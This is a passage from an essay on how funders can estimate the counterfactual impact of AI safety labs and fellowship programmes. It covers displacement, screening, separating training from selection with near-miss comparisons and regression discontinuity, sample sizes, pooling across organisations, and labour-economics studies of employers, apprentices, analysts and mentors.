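where p is the probability that someone else would have filled the job, j is what that person would have done in it, and e is what they do now. If their current job would otherwise have gone to a third person, e should include only what they add there.

Suppose that without the lab, Ines would have gone into finance, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the institute would have hired a newcomer in her place. The newcomer would have completed three evaluations there but completes only one elsewhere, so displacement is 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6 evaluations. Ines completed six, so the lab's contribution is 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. If the institute would certainly have hired someone as good as Ines, and that person has left the field, displacement is six and the lab has contributed nothing. If that person now completes four evaluations elsewhere, displacement is two and the lab's contribution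 is four.

The value of p depends heavily on whether the employer has a fixed number of posts. Some of the bigger organisations that MATS Research interviewed had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. If one of these organisations hires an alumnus, somebody else probably loses a place. A small non-profit that creates a job whenever it meets someone good enough may displace nobody by hiring an alumnus.

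### Are applicants, mentors or jobs scarce?

There are plenty of applicants for junior research places. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run AI safety programmes, wrote in 2026 that more than 20 research fellowships had launched in recent years and that they expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. According to MATS, about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and it made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. Many of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but MATS said of an earlier round that those who narrowly missed a place were generally quite talented.

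Supervision is much scarcer, according to the 23 interviews by MATS Research. Even employers with enough money were very selective, because each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of their supervision falls. When MATS surveyed its mentors earlier, in winter 2023–24, 95 per cent said that another fellow would have taken time from their own projects.

Because mentors are scarce, a former employee who takes a junior job needing close supervision probably takes the place of another junior, so displacement is high. A former employee who can supervise others might fill a job that would have stayed empty, and the people they supervise might not have entered the field without them. Suppose the alumnus supervises two newcomers who would otherwise have left the field, and each newcomer completes three evaluations. Other people then do six more evaluations because of the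 alumnus, so displacement is negative. By this measure, a lab that keeps researchers long enough for them to become good supervisors may add more than one that trains more beginners.

Jobs outside research seem to have a different problem, a shortage of suitable applicants. In April 2026, someone fairly new to AI safety reviewed three years of published material and reported anecdotal evidence that openings for generalists, who do operations or run programmes, often attracted hundreds of applicants but almost nobody suitable. Senior operations staff were particularly hard to find. The reviewer put the number of people making AI safety grants worldwide at 30 to 60, and found almost no public information about what policy organisations needed. Kairos and Constellation also want to make generalist careers easier to enter, but they present their evidence while advertising their own residency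 for generalists.

These findings suggest rough starting assumptions for displacement, which a lab should replace when it has evidence about a particular job.

| Alumnus's next job | Other candidates | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | Many, but few people to supervise them | Probably high |
| Senior researcher who supervises others | Scarce, according to employers | Low, perhaps negative |
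| Senior operations manager | Many applicants, few suitable | Probably low |
| Policy specialist | Little public evidence | Unknown |

The evidence is weaker than the number of sources suggests. The April review relied heavily on MATS, whose interviews included fewer people from policy than from technical research. Employers also have an incentive to keep saying that good people are scarce, since doing so has no downside for them and may bring more applicants. Organisations told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of it, so their answers may soon be out of date.

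An employer may also overlook replacements. 80,000 Hours, which now searches for candidates for employers, wrote in 2026 that roughly half of the people hired through its searches had never been in its database. Even if nobody else in a manager's network could have done a job, somebody outside it might have.

Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Employers could publish how long posts stay open, how often they readvertise them, how many applicants reach the final stage, and why searches fail. If junior posts fill in three weeks while senior posts stay open for nine months, a funder has good reason to assume different rates of displacement for the two.

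### Screening saves employers effort

A lab may also help employers by finding good people, even if it teaches those people nothing. Hiring takes time from senior staff, who are already scarce, and a trusted reference can save some of that time. Some of the apparent selection effect would then be a real benefit of the lab.

The value of screening depends on how hard it is to recognise a good researcher. MATS found that a coding test used in its admissions predicted who got a place, but not how highly mentors later rated those who did. In the same analysis, it concluded that application data explained at most about 25 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, although its figures for three rounds were 8, 34 and 26 per cent. These results cover only people who got in, so applications may be better at ruling out weak candidates than at ranking strong ones. Even so, an employer probably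 learns far more from someone who worked beside a candidate for two years than from an application.

A lab may give employers better information about a candidate than a fellowship does. Employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, because they could then test four or five times as many candidates, although they would get less research from them. A former manager at a lab can describe how someone chose projects, recovered from bad results and worked without help, which are much harder to see in an interview.

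The value of the benefit depends on what the employer would have spent to find someone equally good. If the institute would have used 60 hours of senior staff time to find and test someone like Ines, but a reference from her lab reduced this to 20, the lab saved the institute 40 hours, or 2 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year. That is small compared with Ines's three years of work, even if an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth several of hers.

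Screening is more valuable if it helps the employer hire a better person. But if the funder has already compared Ines's work with the runner-up's, adding that improvement again would count it twice. Screening can also do harm, because employers who rely on one lab's name to save time may stop looking at good applicants from elsewhere.

### Questions for the hiring manager

The best time to ask a manager is within a few weeks of the hire, while they still remember the other candidates and don't yet know how well the new person will do. These questions cover most of what a funder needs to estimate displacement and screening:

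- Would this job have existed if the person had not been available?
- Was there another candidate you would have offered it to? If so, how much of the same work could they have done in the first year?
- If you would have kept looking, how long do you think it would have taken, and who would have done the work in the meantime?
- Do you know what the runner-up is doing now?
- How did you find the person you hired? Would you have considered them without their time at the lab or a reference from someone there?
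- How many hours did your staff spend on the search, and how many more would they have needed without that reference?
- Who will supervise the new person, and what would that supervisor have done with the time?
- Will the new person supervise anyone? Could you have hired those people otherwise?

A manager may overstate the gap between the person they chose and the other candidates, because a larger gap makes their decision look better. The funder can check this against scores or notes from the final interviews, which the employer can share without names. Managers who are friends of the lab's director may also overstate the lab's influence, so the funder should contact them directly.

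A lab with 40 former staff can do this for a random sample of ten, plus anyone else whose work makes up a large part of the total, rather than for every job all 40 have held. If a manager can't remember the runner-up or won't discuss the search, the lab should calculate the result twice, with p set to 0 and then to 1, and publish both.

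## Separate the effect of training from the effect of selective hiring

Former staff, their referees and their new managers can only give opinions about how the former staff's careers would have gone without the organisation. A funder can check those opinions by looking up the later jobs of a comparison group of people who did not work there. It is difficult, however, to find people similar enough to those the organisation hired.

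### What the gap between hires and others contains

Suppose 80 per cent of the people a lab hired are working in AI safety five years later, compared with 20 per cent of the applicants it rejected. The gap is 60 points, but many of the rejected applicants never had a realistic chance of a career in the field. Near-misses, the applicants the lab almost hired, are a better comparison. If 50 per cent of them are working in the field, the gap halves to 30 points.

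Let Y₁ be the share of a group who would work in the field after a job at the lab, and Y₀ the share who would do so without one. Then

observed gap = Y₁(hires) − Y₀(others)

= [Y₁(hires) − Y₀(hires)] + [Y₀(hires) − Y₀(others)].

The first bracket is the training effect. The second is the selection effect, which is how much better the hires would have done than the others without ever working at the lab. Y₀(hires) appears in both brackets, and nobody can observe it. Suppose it is 65 per cent.

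| Comparison group | Share in the field | Observed gap | Training effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | 20% | 60 points | 15 | 45 |
| Near-misses | 50% | 30 points | 15 | 15 |

The training effect is the same in both rows. Switching to near-misses removes 30 points of selection effect from the gap, but half of the remaining gap is still due to selection. A funder sees only the first three columns. From these it can conclude that the training effect is at most 30 points, provided that, without the lab, the hires would have done at least as well as the near-misses, and that the near-misses did not get similar training elsewhere.

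That second condition often fails. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, a post for people who run such programmes, includes a letter from the Lisbon AI Safety Hub that directs rejected applicants to further study, invites them to its events and encourages them to apply again. An applicant who narrowly missed a place may also get into a rival programme. The comparison is then with the next-best training rather than with no training, as it is for people who decline a lab's offer.

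Selective hiring can favour commitment as well as ability. MATS scored applicants for its summer 2026 round on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors put 3.8 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth on their ranked lists. People who already share an organisation's view of the risks are presumably more likely to stay in the field, whatever their experience there. A lab that asks candidates why they care about alignment also selects for commitment, so it should expect high retention even if its training is poor.

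### An audit of 17 talent programmes

None of the 17 talent programmes in the 2026 audit had published a comparison group of any kind or fixed its outcome measures before a round began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two published caveats beside their headline figure, and one published its full cost per outcome. The auditor, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, used AI to find their published figures and then checked each one against the programme's own page.

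She estimated that funders had spent at least $70 million on such programmes. Every programme she looked at scores its applicants numerically, rejects most of them and keeps their contact details, so each already has a group of narrowly rejected applicants to study.

She also thought that the best-funded programmes disclosed the least. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reported that 25 per cent of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or give the number of graduates. AI Safety Camp, with a budget of at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. A MATS staff member explained the contrast differently, saying that AI Safety Camp had struggled to raise money and needed the assessment, while richer programmes had little reason to pay for one.

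The audit covered only published evidence, and some programmes had evidence they had not published. ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used in a funding application. The assessment included a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an attempt to adjust for people who had not replied. It had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next round.

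### Regression discontinuity, step by step

The auditor proposed regression discontinuity, a method researchers use when a score determines who gets something. People just above the cut-off get a place and people just below it do not, but the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If those just above the cut-off go on to have distinctly better careers than those just below, the place is the likely cause.

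A programme could do this with records it already holds:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. Collect the application scores from past rounds and note the cut-off in each.
3. Look up the careers of admitted applicants and near-misses from public sources, in the same way for both groups. The person who codes the jobs should not know who got in.
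4. Plot the share working in the field against the score, and fit a separate line on each side of the cut-off.
5. Measure the vertical jump between the two lines where they meet the cut-off.

Imagine that the earlier figures came from a fellowship that scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Among near-misses who scored between 60 and 70, the share in the field rises steadily from 45 to 55 per cent, an average of 50. Among those admitted, with scores from 70 to 90, it rises from 70 to 90 per cent, an average of 80. The averages differ by 30 points, but at the cut-off

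training effect = 70 − 55 = 15 points.

The other 15 points reflect the fact that people with higher scores do better on both sides of the line.

The result depends on the assumption that nothing except admission changes at 70. An evaluator can test this by checking whether people just above and just below the cut-off had similar publications and experience when they applied. An unusually large number of applicants at exactly 70 would suggest that someone had raised the scores of favoured applicants to get them admitted. The evaluator should also repeat the calculation with a narrower band of scores, because treating a curved relationship as straight over 20 points can produce a false jump at the cut-off.

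Applicants gave their details only so that the programme could choose among them. The auditor therefore advised programmes that want to study past applicants' careers to ask them for consent or document a legal basis for using their data, and to replace names with codes. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent.

### How much chance is there in a score?

The auditor supported her claim that applicants near a cut-off differ little by citing a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On a ten-point scale of promise, the average change in rating was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who eventually looked strongest had at first looked "somewhat above average" and "below average".

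These ratings come from an addendum to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post encouraging people not to take rejection too seriously. The anonymous researcher listed people from meetings held before 2021, then guessed how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now. The researcher warned against taking the early ratings too seriously because they are memories. They are also based on single conversations, whereas a selection panel has application forms and test results.

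People probably remember their first impressions as more accurate than they were, because they find it hard to forget that someone later succeeded. The real changes may therefore have been larger than 1.37. Most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8, so even a change of that size could move someone from the bottom half of the group to the top. This is some evidence that experts struggle to spot talent in a meeting, but it tells us little about applicants who score 69 and 71.

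MATS has more relevant evidence, since its application data explained only a small part of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The post on noisy evaluations suggests some reasons for this. For instance, first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme spend about ten minutes on each application.

Regression discontinuity works even if the score is very accurate, as long as applicants' prospects rise smoothly through the cut-off. How much chance affects the ranking matters much more for the simpler comparison between the average hire and the average near-miss, because that comparison doesn't remove the remaining difference in ability.

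### Objections to the design

The most talented participants may matter most, and they are far above the cut-off. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good accepted that the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates for a course were about equally good, but thought the course was mostly for the best three, who might achieve more than the other twelve combined. The auditor replied that such people were also the most likely to enter the field without help. That may be true, but Ines would have entered anyway and still completed two more evaluations because of her lab. The auditor accepted that her own method would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would help less with deciding whether a programme should exist.

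The same commenter pointed out that some programmes have no fixed number of places and admit everyone who meets an absolute standard. This is not a serious obstacle. A standard set in advance may even be better for this purpose than a quota, since nobody can move it to admit a particular person. The problem arises if organisers look at the applicants before setting the standard.

Mentors' choices are a more serious obstacle, at least at MATS. In summer 2026 a central score decided which applicants reached the mentors, but the mentors then chose whom to take. The lowest scorers who got through almost never won a place, so crossing the numerical line hardly changed anyone's chance of admission. When a cut-off only raises the chance of getting in, the evaluator has to divide:

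training effect = jump in outcomes ÷ jump in admissions.

Suppose crossing the line raised the chance of admission from 0 to 2 per cent, and the programme increased its fellows' chance of working in the field by 15 percentage points. The jump in outcomes at the line would be 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a jump that small would take more than 400,000 applicants on each side of the line, and MATS had 2,203 in total. Some people also reached the mentors without the required score, so the line did not fully separate those who advanced from those who did not. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes one such group, whom a language model had recommended to particular mentors. About 11 per cent of them made a mentor's ranked list, compared with about 19 per cent of those who had advanced in the usual way.

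The mentors' own cutoff between offers and the waiting list is a better dividing line. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waiting list. An evaluator could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person that mentor put on that list. Mentors look for different things, so comparing people ranked by the same mentor would remove some of the selection effect, but the mentor still had reasons for preferring one to the other. Some people on the waiting list may also have received a place later.

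Another commenter wanted MATS to go further and, for one round, admit people at random from among its best applicants. The staff member objected that mentors volunteer their time and would not accept fellows they had not chosen. He also thought that every round mattered, with powerful AI perhaps only a few years away, and that important results such as new organisations would take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they do not apply to a study of past rounds. Such a study would not change any admissions, as the auditor pointed out of her design, and the 18 months have already passed for the older rounds.

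MATS already has a tracker for the papers and citations of people from its fifth to ninth rounds. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes the tracker, which has 584 entries and is linked to those people's applications. MATS would still need to run the same search on applicants it narrowly rejected. It could instead survey them directly. Paying each person on the 2026 waiting list $50 to respond, a sum one commenter suggested, would cost $3,150.

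The staff member also disclosed that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact. He doubted that an outside evaluator would automatically do better, because judging this work requires detailed knowledge of AI safety. Critics replied that a grantmaker compares possible grants, which is different from measuring what one programme caused. He later agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable but thought one would be hard to hire. The private investigations may well be good, but until Coefficient Giving publishes them, other funders and potential applicants can't tell whether they include a comparison group.

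Even with publication, an organisation could still run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering. The auditor's remedy was to post the outcome definitions and planned calculations publicly, with a date, before anyone sees the data.

### Comparison groups for a lab

A lab might hire three people in a year, after interviews and trials that don't produce a single score. It can't fit two lines to so few applicants, but it can record whom it nearly hired and why it didn't hire them.

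| Comparison group | What makes them different from hires | Likely error in the training effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finalists | Interviewers preferred someone else | Too high |
| People who declined an offer | They often had better alternatives | Too low |
| Unsuccessful work-trial candidates | The lab watched them work and chose others | Too high |
| Matched peers who never applied | They may care less about the field | Too high |
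| Candidates whom a hiring freeze blocked | They entered a different job market | Either direction |

Training at another organisation would push all five estimates down.

For each post, the lab should compare the person it hired with the runner-up, since both wanted the same job in the same year. But interviewers may have preferred the hire because of a colleague's recommendation, which hiring managers told MATS they valued above most other evidence. In that case, the hire had better contacts before arriving, and an evaluator could easily credit the lab for the effect of those contacts.

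Applicants rejected for reasons that have little to do with ability make an unusually fair comparison with those who were hired. The post on noisy evaluations mentions candidates who lost out because an employer lacked money or positions, and a very qualified one whom an employer rejected through a clerical error and later hired for the same job. A lab that can't choose between two finalists could also toss a coin, tell them so, and follow both of their careers. Collecting a useful number of such pairs would take many years, but none of the comparisons would be affected by selective hiring.

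Comparing hires with people who declined offers has the opposite bias from comparing them with runners-up. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who interviewed with 12 of the 40 mentors and received offers from five, an unusually high number for that round, but chose a different opportunity. A lab can use the two comparisons to set lower and upper limits on the effect of training. If 80 per cent of its hires, 75 per cent of those who declined and 50 per cent of the runners-up are in the field, training probably raises the share who stay by 5 to 30 percentage points.

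A work trial gives the lab far more information about a candidate's skills, and an evaluator can compare a hire with a rejected candidate who did equally well on the same tasks. But skill at the time of the trial may not be what the lab was looking for. Beth Barnes, who ran the team that became METR, writes in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that she usually wanted to know how fast someone would grow, which is harder to assess. She turned down some people who she thought had better technical skills than she had at their age. If a lab succeeds in hiring people who learn quickly, they will improve more than the rejected candidates even if the lab teaches them nothing. Measuring everyone's skills before and after would not remove this bias, because the two groups differ in how fast they improve.

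Barnes also noticed that candidates' performance in a trial depended on chance factors, such as whether they worked in the office and how much energy Barnes had for managing them. This made her decisions harder but would help an evaluator, because who got the job depended partly on luck.

When a lab has kept no records of applicants, an evaluator has to compare its hires with peers who never applied. The evaluator might match each hire with someone who finished a doctorate in the same research group in the same year, with a similar number of papers. Matching can only account for recorded differences. Peers who had published on AI safety before the hire joined the lab are a safer choice, because they had already shown at least some interest in the field.

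A hiring freeze lets researchers measure the effect of selection directly. Suppose a lab interviews and ranks candidates, but its university then forbids it to hire, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute from 2020. The first choice and the runner-up both go elsewhere, so any later difference between them is due to selection. In normal years the difference also includes the effect of training, which can be found by subtracting the difference measured during the freeze.

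| | First choice in the field | Runner-up in the field | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal years | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| During the freeze | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Difference | | | 15 points |

This calculation assumes that the lab was equally good at choosing people in both periods, which may not be true if strong candidates hear about the trouble and stop applying. The lab must also have finished its ranking before the freeze, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

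### Leaving is a second selection

Comparing the people a lab hired with those it nearly hired addresses selection at hiring. But an alumni record includes only people who later left, who may not be typical of everyone who joined.

Two hypothetical labs each hire ten people. The two groups are equally able and equally well trained. After training, five people at each lab can complete four evaluations a year, and the other five can complete one. The first lab pays badly, and AI companies recruit its five strongest researchers. The second pays well enough to keep its strongest five but does not renew the contracts of the other five. The first lab's alumni complete an average of four evaluations a year and the second's complete one, although the average for all ten hires is 2.5 at both labs.

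A lab's alumni record can improve because the lab fails to keep good researchers. Their early departures can also make its training look harmful. If companies recruit the best researchers after a year while the rest stay for four, the alumni who spent the least time at the lab will have the most impressive careers.

The simplest correction is to follow everyone the lab hired from the date they joined, including those who are still there, and compare them with applicants it nearly hired, followed from the same date. But current staff automatically count as working in the field, which makes a lab that keeps people for a long time look better. The lab should report current staff separately and add a later follow-up date by which most of them will have left.

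The record should also state why each person left, according to both the person and their manager. The categories could be a better offer, a contract that ended, dismissal, a closed project, and personal reasons. They don't rate the person's ability. Barnes once hoped to extend a fixed-term job at an AI lab, which instead offered her a very junior role as an operations assistant. There was also talk at an AI lab of firing her because people weren't excited about her work. She went on to lead METR's original team. An employer that didn't renew her contract could hardly claim to have recognised her potential, though she may still have learnt something useful there.

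When an organisation closes, everybody leaves, including the people it wanted to keep. This removes much of the selection in who leaves, so an evaluator can compare staff who had been there for three years with staff who had just arrived. The comparison is weaker if people saw the closure coming, because those with the best alternatives usually leave first.

### How many people a comparison needs

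Even a perfect comparison group will give an unreliable answer if it is too small. By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's statistical power), and allow a 5 per cent chance of finding one when none exists. To compare two shares p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

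The 7.85 comes from those two conventions. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

| Share in the field: hires and comparison group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 36 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 |

A lab comparing 40 hires with 40 near-misses would have an 18 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 80 and 70 per cent. If it observed those figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 9 points of harm to 29 points of benefit. Comparing the 126 people with offers from MATS with the 63 on its waiting list could reliably detect a difference of about 20 points, but not one of 10.

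Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it must separate the effect of admission from the effect of the score. If scores are evenly spread on both sides of the cut-off and the trend is a straight line, it needs about four times as many people, or nearly 1,200 on each side, to distinguish 80 per cent from 70 per cent.

Measuring the value of people's work is harder still, because one person can dominate the total. In the lab with 40 leavers, one founder accounted for 152 of the 200 quality-weighted researcher-years, so the average was 5 and the standard deviation was 23.6. With that much variation, the lab would need about 1,400 people in each group to show that it had doubled its alumni's average from 2.5 to 5. A single lab will never have that many, so it should use the comparison group to estimate whether people stay in the field, and use interviews and expert ratings to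 assess the quality of their work.

One commenter on the audit feared that a small study would fail to find an effect and that readers would conclude the programme didn't work. Another replied that the result wouldn't justify that conclusion. An evaluator can claim that a programme has no important effect only if every effect in the confidence interval is too small to matter. For the lab with 40 hires, the interval includes both serious harm and a large benefit, so the result should change a funder's mind only a little.

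### Pooling results across organisations

If ten labs each contributed 29 hires and 29 near-misses, together they would have enough people to detect a difference of 10 points. But they can't simply put all the hires in one group and all the near-misses in another. Suppose two labs have no effect on whether people stay in the field. At the first, which attracts very committed applicants, 90 per cent of both hires and near-misses stay, while at the second, 50 per cent of both do.

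| | Hires who stay | Near-misses who stay |
|---|---|---|
| First lab | 27 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Second lab | 5 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Combined | 32 of 40 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The combined figures show a benefit of 20 points that neither lab produced. It appears only because the first lab supplied most of the hires and the second supplied most of the near-misses. An evaluator should calculate the difference within each lab first and then average these, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

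The auditor acknowledged that a pooled average cannot show whether a particular programme works. A compromise is to move each lab's own result towards the average, by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is:

adjusted estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × average of all labs,

where w = (variance of true effects between labs) ÷ (that variance + variance of the lab's own estimate).

Suppose a lab compares 40 hires with 40 near-misses and finds a benefit of 10 points, with a standard error of 9.6. If the average effect across labs is 4 points and the labs' true effects have a standard deviation of 5, w is 0.21 and the adjusted estimate is about 5 points. The lab's own data get only about a fifth of the weight because a sample of 80 people gives such an imprecise estimate.

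Pooling works only if organisations use the same follow-up dates and the same definition of working in the field. They also have to share application records, because somebody who narrowly misses a job at one lab may get one at another, and would then appear in the data as both a near-miss and a hire. This overlap could be large, as it was among the fellows in Clay's dataset. Leaving such people out would make the near-misses look less successful than they were. It is better to keep them in and report how many found similar training elsewhere, so that readers can see what the labs are being compared with.

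Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database in which people can consent to programmes sharing information about their applications and participation. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how its grantees track outcomes. A funder that supports several labs could do more than either by requiring them, as a condition of its grants, to share anonymised records of the applicants they narrowly rejected.

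## Use studies of employers, mentors and training posts as a starting estimate

Until labs share records, a funder can use evidence from occupations in which many more people change jobs. Economists have followed tens of thousands of young workers through social security records, and other researchers have linked hundreds of thousands of scientists to the people who trained them. None of this work is about AI safety, but it can give a funder a rough idea of how much difference a good employer usually makes, and so how much extra evidence to require for a claim of an unusually large effect.

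### A larger first employer

In *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers*, Arellano-Bover (2020) asked whether starting at a large firm improves the rest of someone's career. He used Spanish social security records for 79,941 men born between 1968 and 1980, and added up each man's income until age 35. Large firms tend to train people more but may also hire more able people, so he needed a comparison that differences in ability would not affect.

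He found one in the timing of large firms' hiring. In 1993, for example, the American company DuPont opened a plant in the Asturias region and hired about 1,000 people. A man who left school there that year was more likely to start his career at DuPont than a man who had left a year earlier or lived in neighbouring Galicia, but there is no reason to think he was more able. Arellano-Bover combined many such episodes to predict the size of each man's first employer from his region, education and expected graduation year, holding regional unemployment constant. Economists call a predictor like this an instrumental variable. It changes someone's chance of getting a particular job but should have no other connection with how well they do later.

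He estimated an elasticity of 0.12 between income and the size of the first employer, so doubling the employer's size raises income by about 9 per cent (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09). The effect was still there at age 35, when 93 per cent of the men had left their first employer. Labs claim this kind of lasting benefit for their alumni.

Part of the benefit came from getting a better next job. Men who started at larger firms also moved to larger second employers, which may have been due more to contacts and credentials than to skill. But Arellano-Bover also found a benefit among men who were unemployed between their first and second jobs. Unemployment should disrupt moves from one good employer to the next but leave most of a person's skills intact, so he took this as a sign that large firms also teach people more.

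In a separate analysis, Arellano-Bover found that a year's experience at the largest firms raised later wages by about 2.5 percentage points more than a year's experience elsewhere, when wages grew by an average of 10 per cent a year over the first eight years of work. This figure is the closest match to a lab's training effect because it compares a year in one job with a year in another, rather than with a year of doing nothing. However, this analysis does not rely on the timing of hiring. It allows for permanent differences between workers, but large firms may also be good at picking people who will improve quickly anyway, as Beth Barnes tried to do in her work trials.

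There are good reasons not to apply the 9 per cent to an alignment lab. It is based mainly on men whose first job depended on which employers happened to be hiring, and these men tended to have less education and come from less urban areas. Only 16 per cent of the whole sample had been to college. Without the instrumental variable, the elasticity is about a quarter as large, or roughly 2 per cent for each doubling in size. Size is also a poor guide to quality in AI safety, where some respected labs have fewer than twenty staff.

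In joint work on how much people learn at different firms, Arellano-Bover found that a year's experience was worth substantially more at some classes of firm than at others. The differences also held among people who had lost their jobs involuntarily and just started at a new firm, which suggests that they took their skills with them. But a firm's visible characteristics only mildly predicted how much its workers learnt, so a funder can't assume that a lab trains people well just because it is large or famous.

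### Apprentices who had to leave

Apprentices, like junior researchers, arrive to learn, and many soon leave. Von Wachter and Bender (2006), in *In the right place at the wrong time*, studied Germans who finished apprenticeships between 1992 and 1994. More than a third left their training firm as soon as they finished. Five years later, they still earned about 10 per cent less than those who stayed, which makes leaving look like a permanent setback.

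But firms try to keep their best apprentices, and firms that lose a lot of apprentices may attract weaker ones. Both make leaving look more harmful than it is. Other apprentices leave because they found something better, which makes leaving look less harmful.

Von Wachter and Bender dealt with this by looking for years in which a firm kept unusually few apprentices. For each person, they calculated

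share of the firm's other apprentices who left that year − the firm's usual share.

If a firm usually loses 35 per cent of its apprentices but loses 60 per cent in one year, the difference is 25 percentage points. Apprentices who finished that year were more likely to have to leave, however good they were. On this comparison, leavers earned about 15 per cent less at first, but the gap disappeared within five years. Only people who left very large firms had lastingly lower earnings.

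After five years, then, the average 10 per cent gap came entirely from differences between the people who left and those who stayed, not from leaving itself. A funder that compared a lab's former staff with its current staff could also mistake such differences for an effect of leaving. It wouldn't know the direction of the error, since a lab may lose its strongest people to AI companies. Von Wachter and Bender's own method could mislead if firms kept fewer apprentices in years when they had trained a less able group. They found no sign of this in the apprentices' recorded characteristics, but they could not observe ability directly.

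The 15 per cent measures what people lost by having to leave the firm. Leavers and stayers had both received the training, so the figure does not measure the training's value, and it would be wrong to enter it as a lab's training effect. The recovery fits Acemoglu and Pischke's description of German apprenticeships as largely general, since people who had to leave could evidently use what they had learnt elsewhere.

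In *Returns to Apprenticeship Training in Austria*, Fersterer, Pischke and Winter-Ebmer got closer to the value of the training itself by studying apprentices at Austrian firms that went out of business. Some apprentices had nearly finished when their firm failed and others had only just begun, so they lost different amounts of training for reasons unrelated to ability. They found that the return on training measured this way was similar to or larger than the return in a simple comparison, and concluded that selection played a fairly small part in their sample.

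This is consistent with the German result, because selection can have a large effect on who leaves a firm and a small one on how long people train. But it does mean a sceptic can't assume that selection explains a lab's entire apparent effect. Comparing long-serving and recent staff after a lab closes relies on the same idea, although one closure would provide very few people to compare.

### Star analysts who changed banks

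Part of what looks like personal skill can come from the workplace. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 stock and bond analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Their stars were the analysts who appeared in the annual rankings of *Institutional Investor* magazine, which asks money managers whose research has helped them most. Fewer than 5 per cent of analysts were ranked in 1996.

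Analysts are good subjects for this question because a new job changes little except the employer. Most who switched firms stayed in the New York area, covered the same industry and served the same clients. Even so, the performance of those who switched fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later.

The decline in performance differed greatly between destinations. A quarter of the moves were from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one, and these analysts' performance fell the most. Those who moved between similar banks, 57 per cent of the total, did worse for two years and then caught up with analysts who had never moved. The remaining 18 per cent went from a smaller bank to one of the biggest, and their performance often didn't decline. According to *Can They Take It With Them?*, a journal article on the same question, stars who moved with colleagues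 also had no significant decline.

One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information from a company. At Merrill, an assistant would have got it in less than an hour. An alignment researcher who leaves an AI company for a university may similarly lose access to engineers, unreleased models and a large computing cluster. To predict what alumni will achieve, a funder needs to consider what their next employer can provide as well as their output at the lab. The results for teams also give some support to treating METR's departure from ARC as a single event, since a team that leaves together keeps some of its working relationships.

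Some of the 20 per cent fall may have happened even if the analysts had stayed. They became stars by having an exceptionally good year, which usually involves some luck, so the next year tends to be worse. Comparing them with stars who stayed removes part of this problem, but not if people tend to change jobs at their peak. Groysberg and colleagues suggest that shareholders believe they do, since a bank's share price fell by an average of 0.74 per cent when it announced that it had hired a star.

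The study also can't show what the first bank taught anyone, because it starts after people have become stars. A funder shouldn't deduct 20 per cent from the expected work of every junior researcher who changes jobs. Groysberg and colleagues also cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers, which attributed 30 per cent of a fund's performance to the manager and 70 per cent to the institution. A lab can't make much use of that result either, because the institution is the manager's current employer. If the same split held in research, most of the credit for an alumnus's work would go to the new employer.

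### Mentors and the people they train

A junior researcher may learn more from one supervisor than from the rest of the organisation. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 and counted how many students each later trained. This count is an unusual measure of success, but mathematicians who trained more students also tended to publish more.

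To estimate what to expect by chance, the study used 1,000 randomised versions of the mathematicians' family tree. In each, students who had graduated in the same year swapped mentors but kept their own later careers. If it made no difference who had trained whom, students would have had the same results in the real tree as in the shuffled ones.

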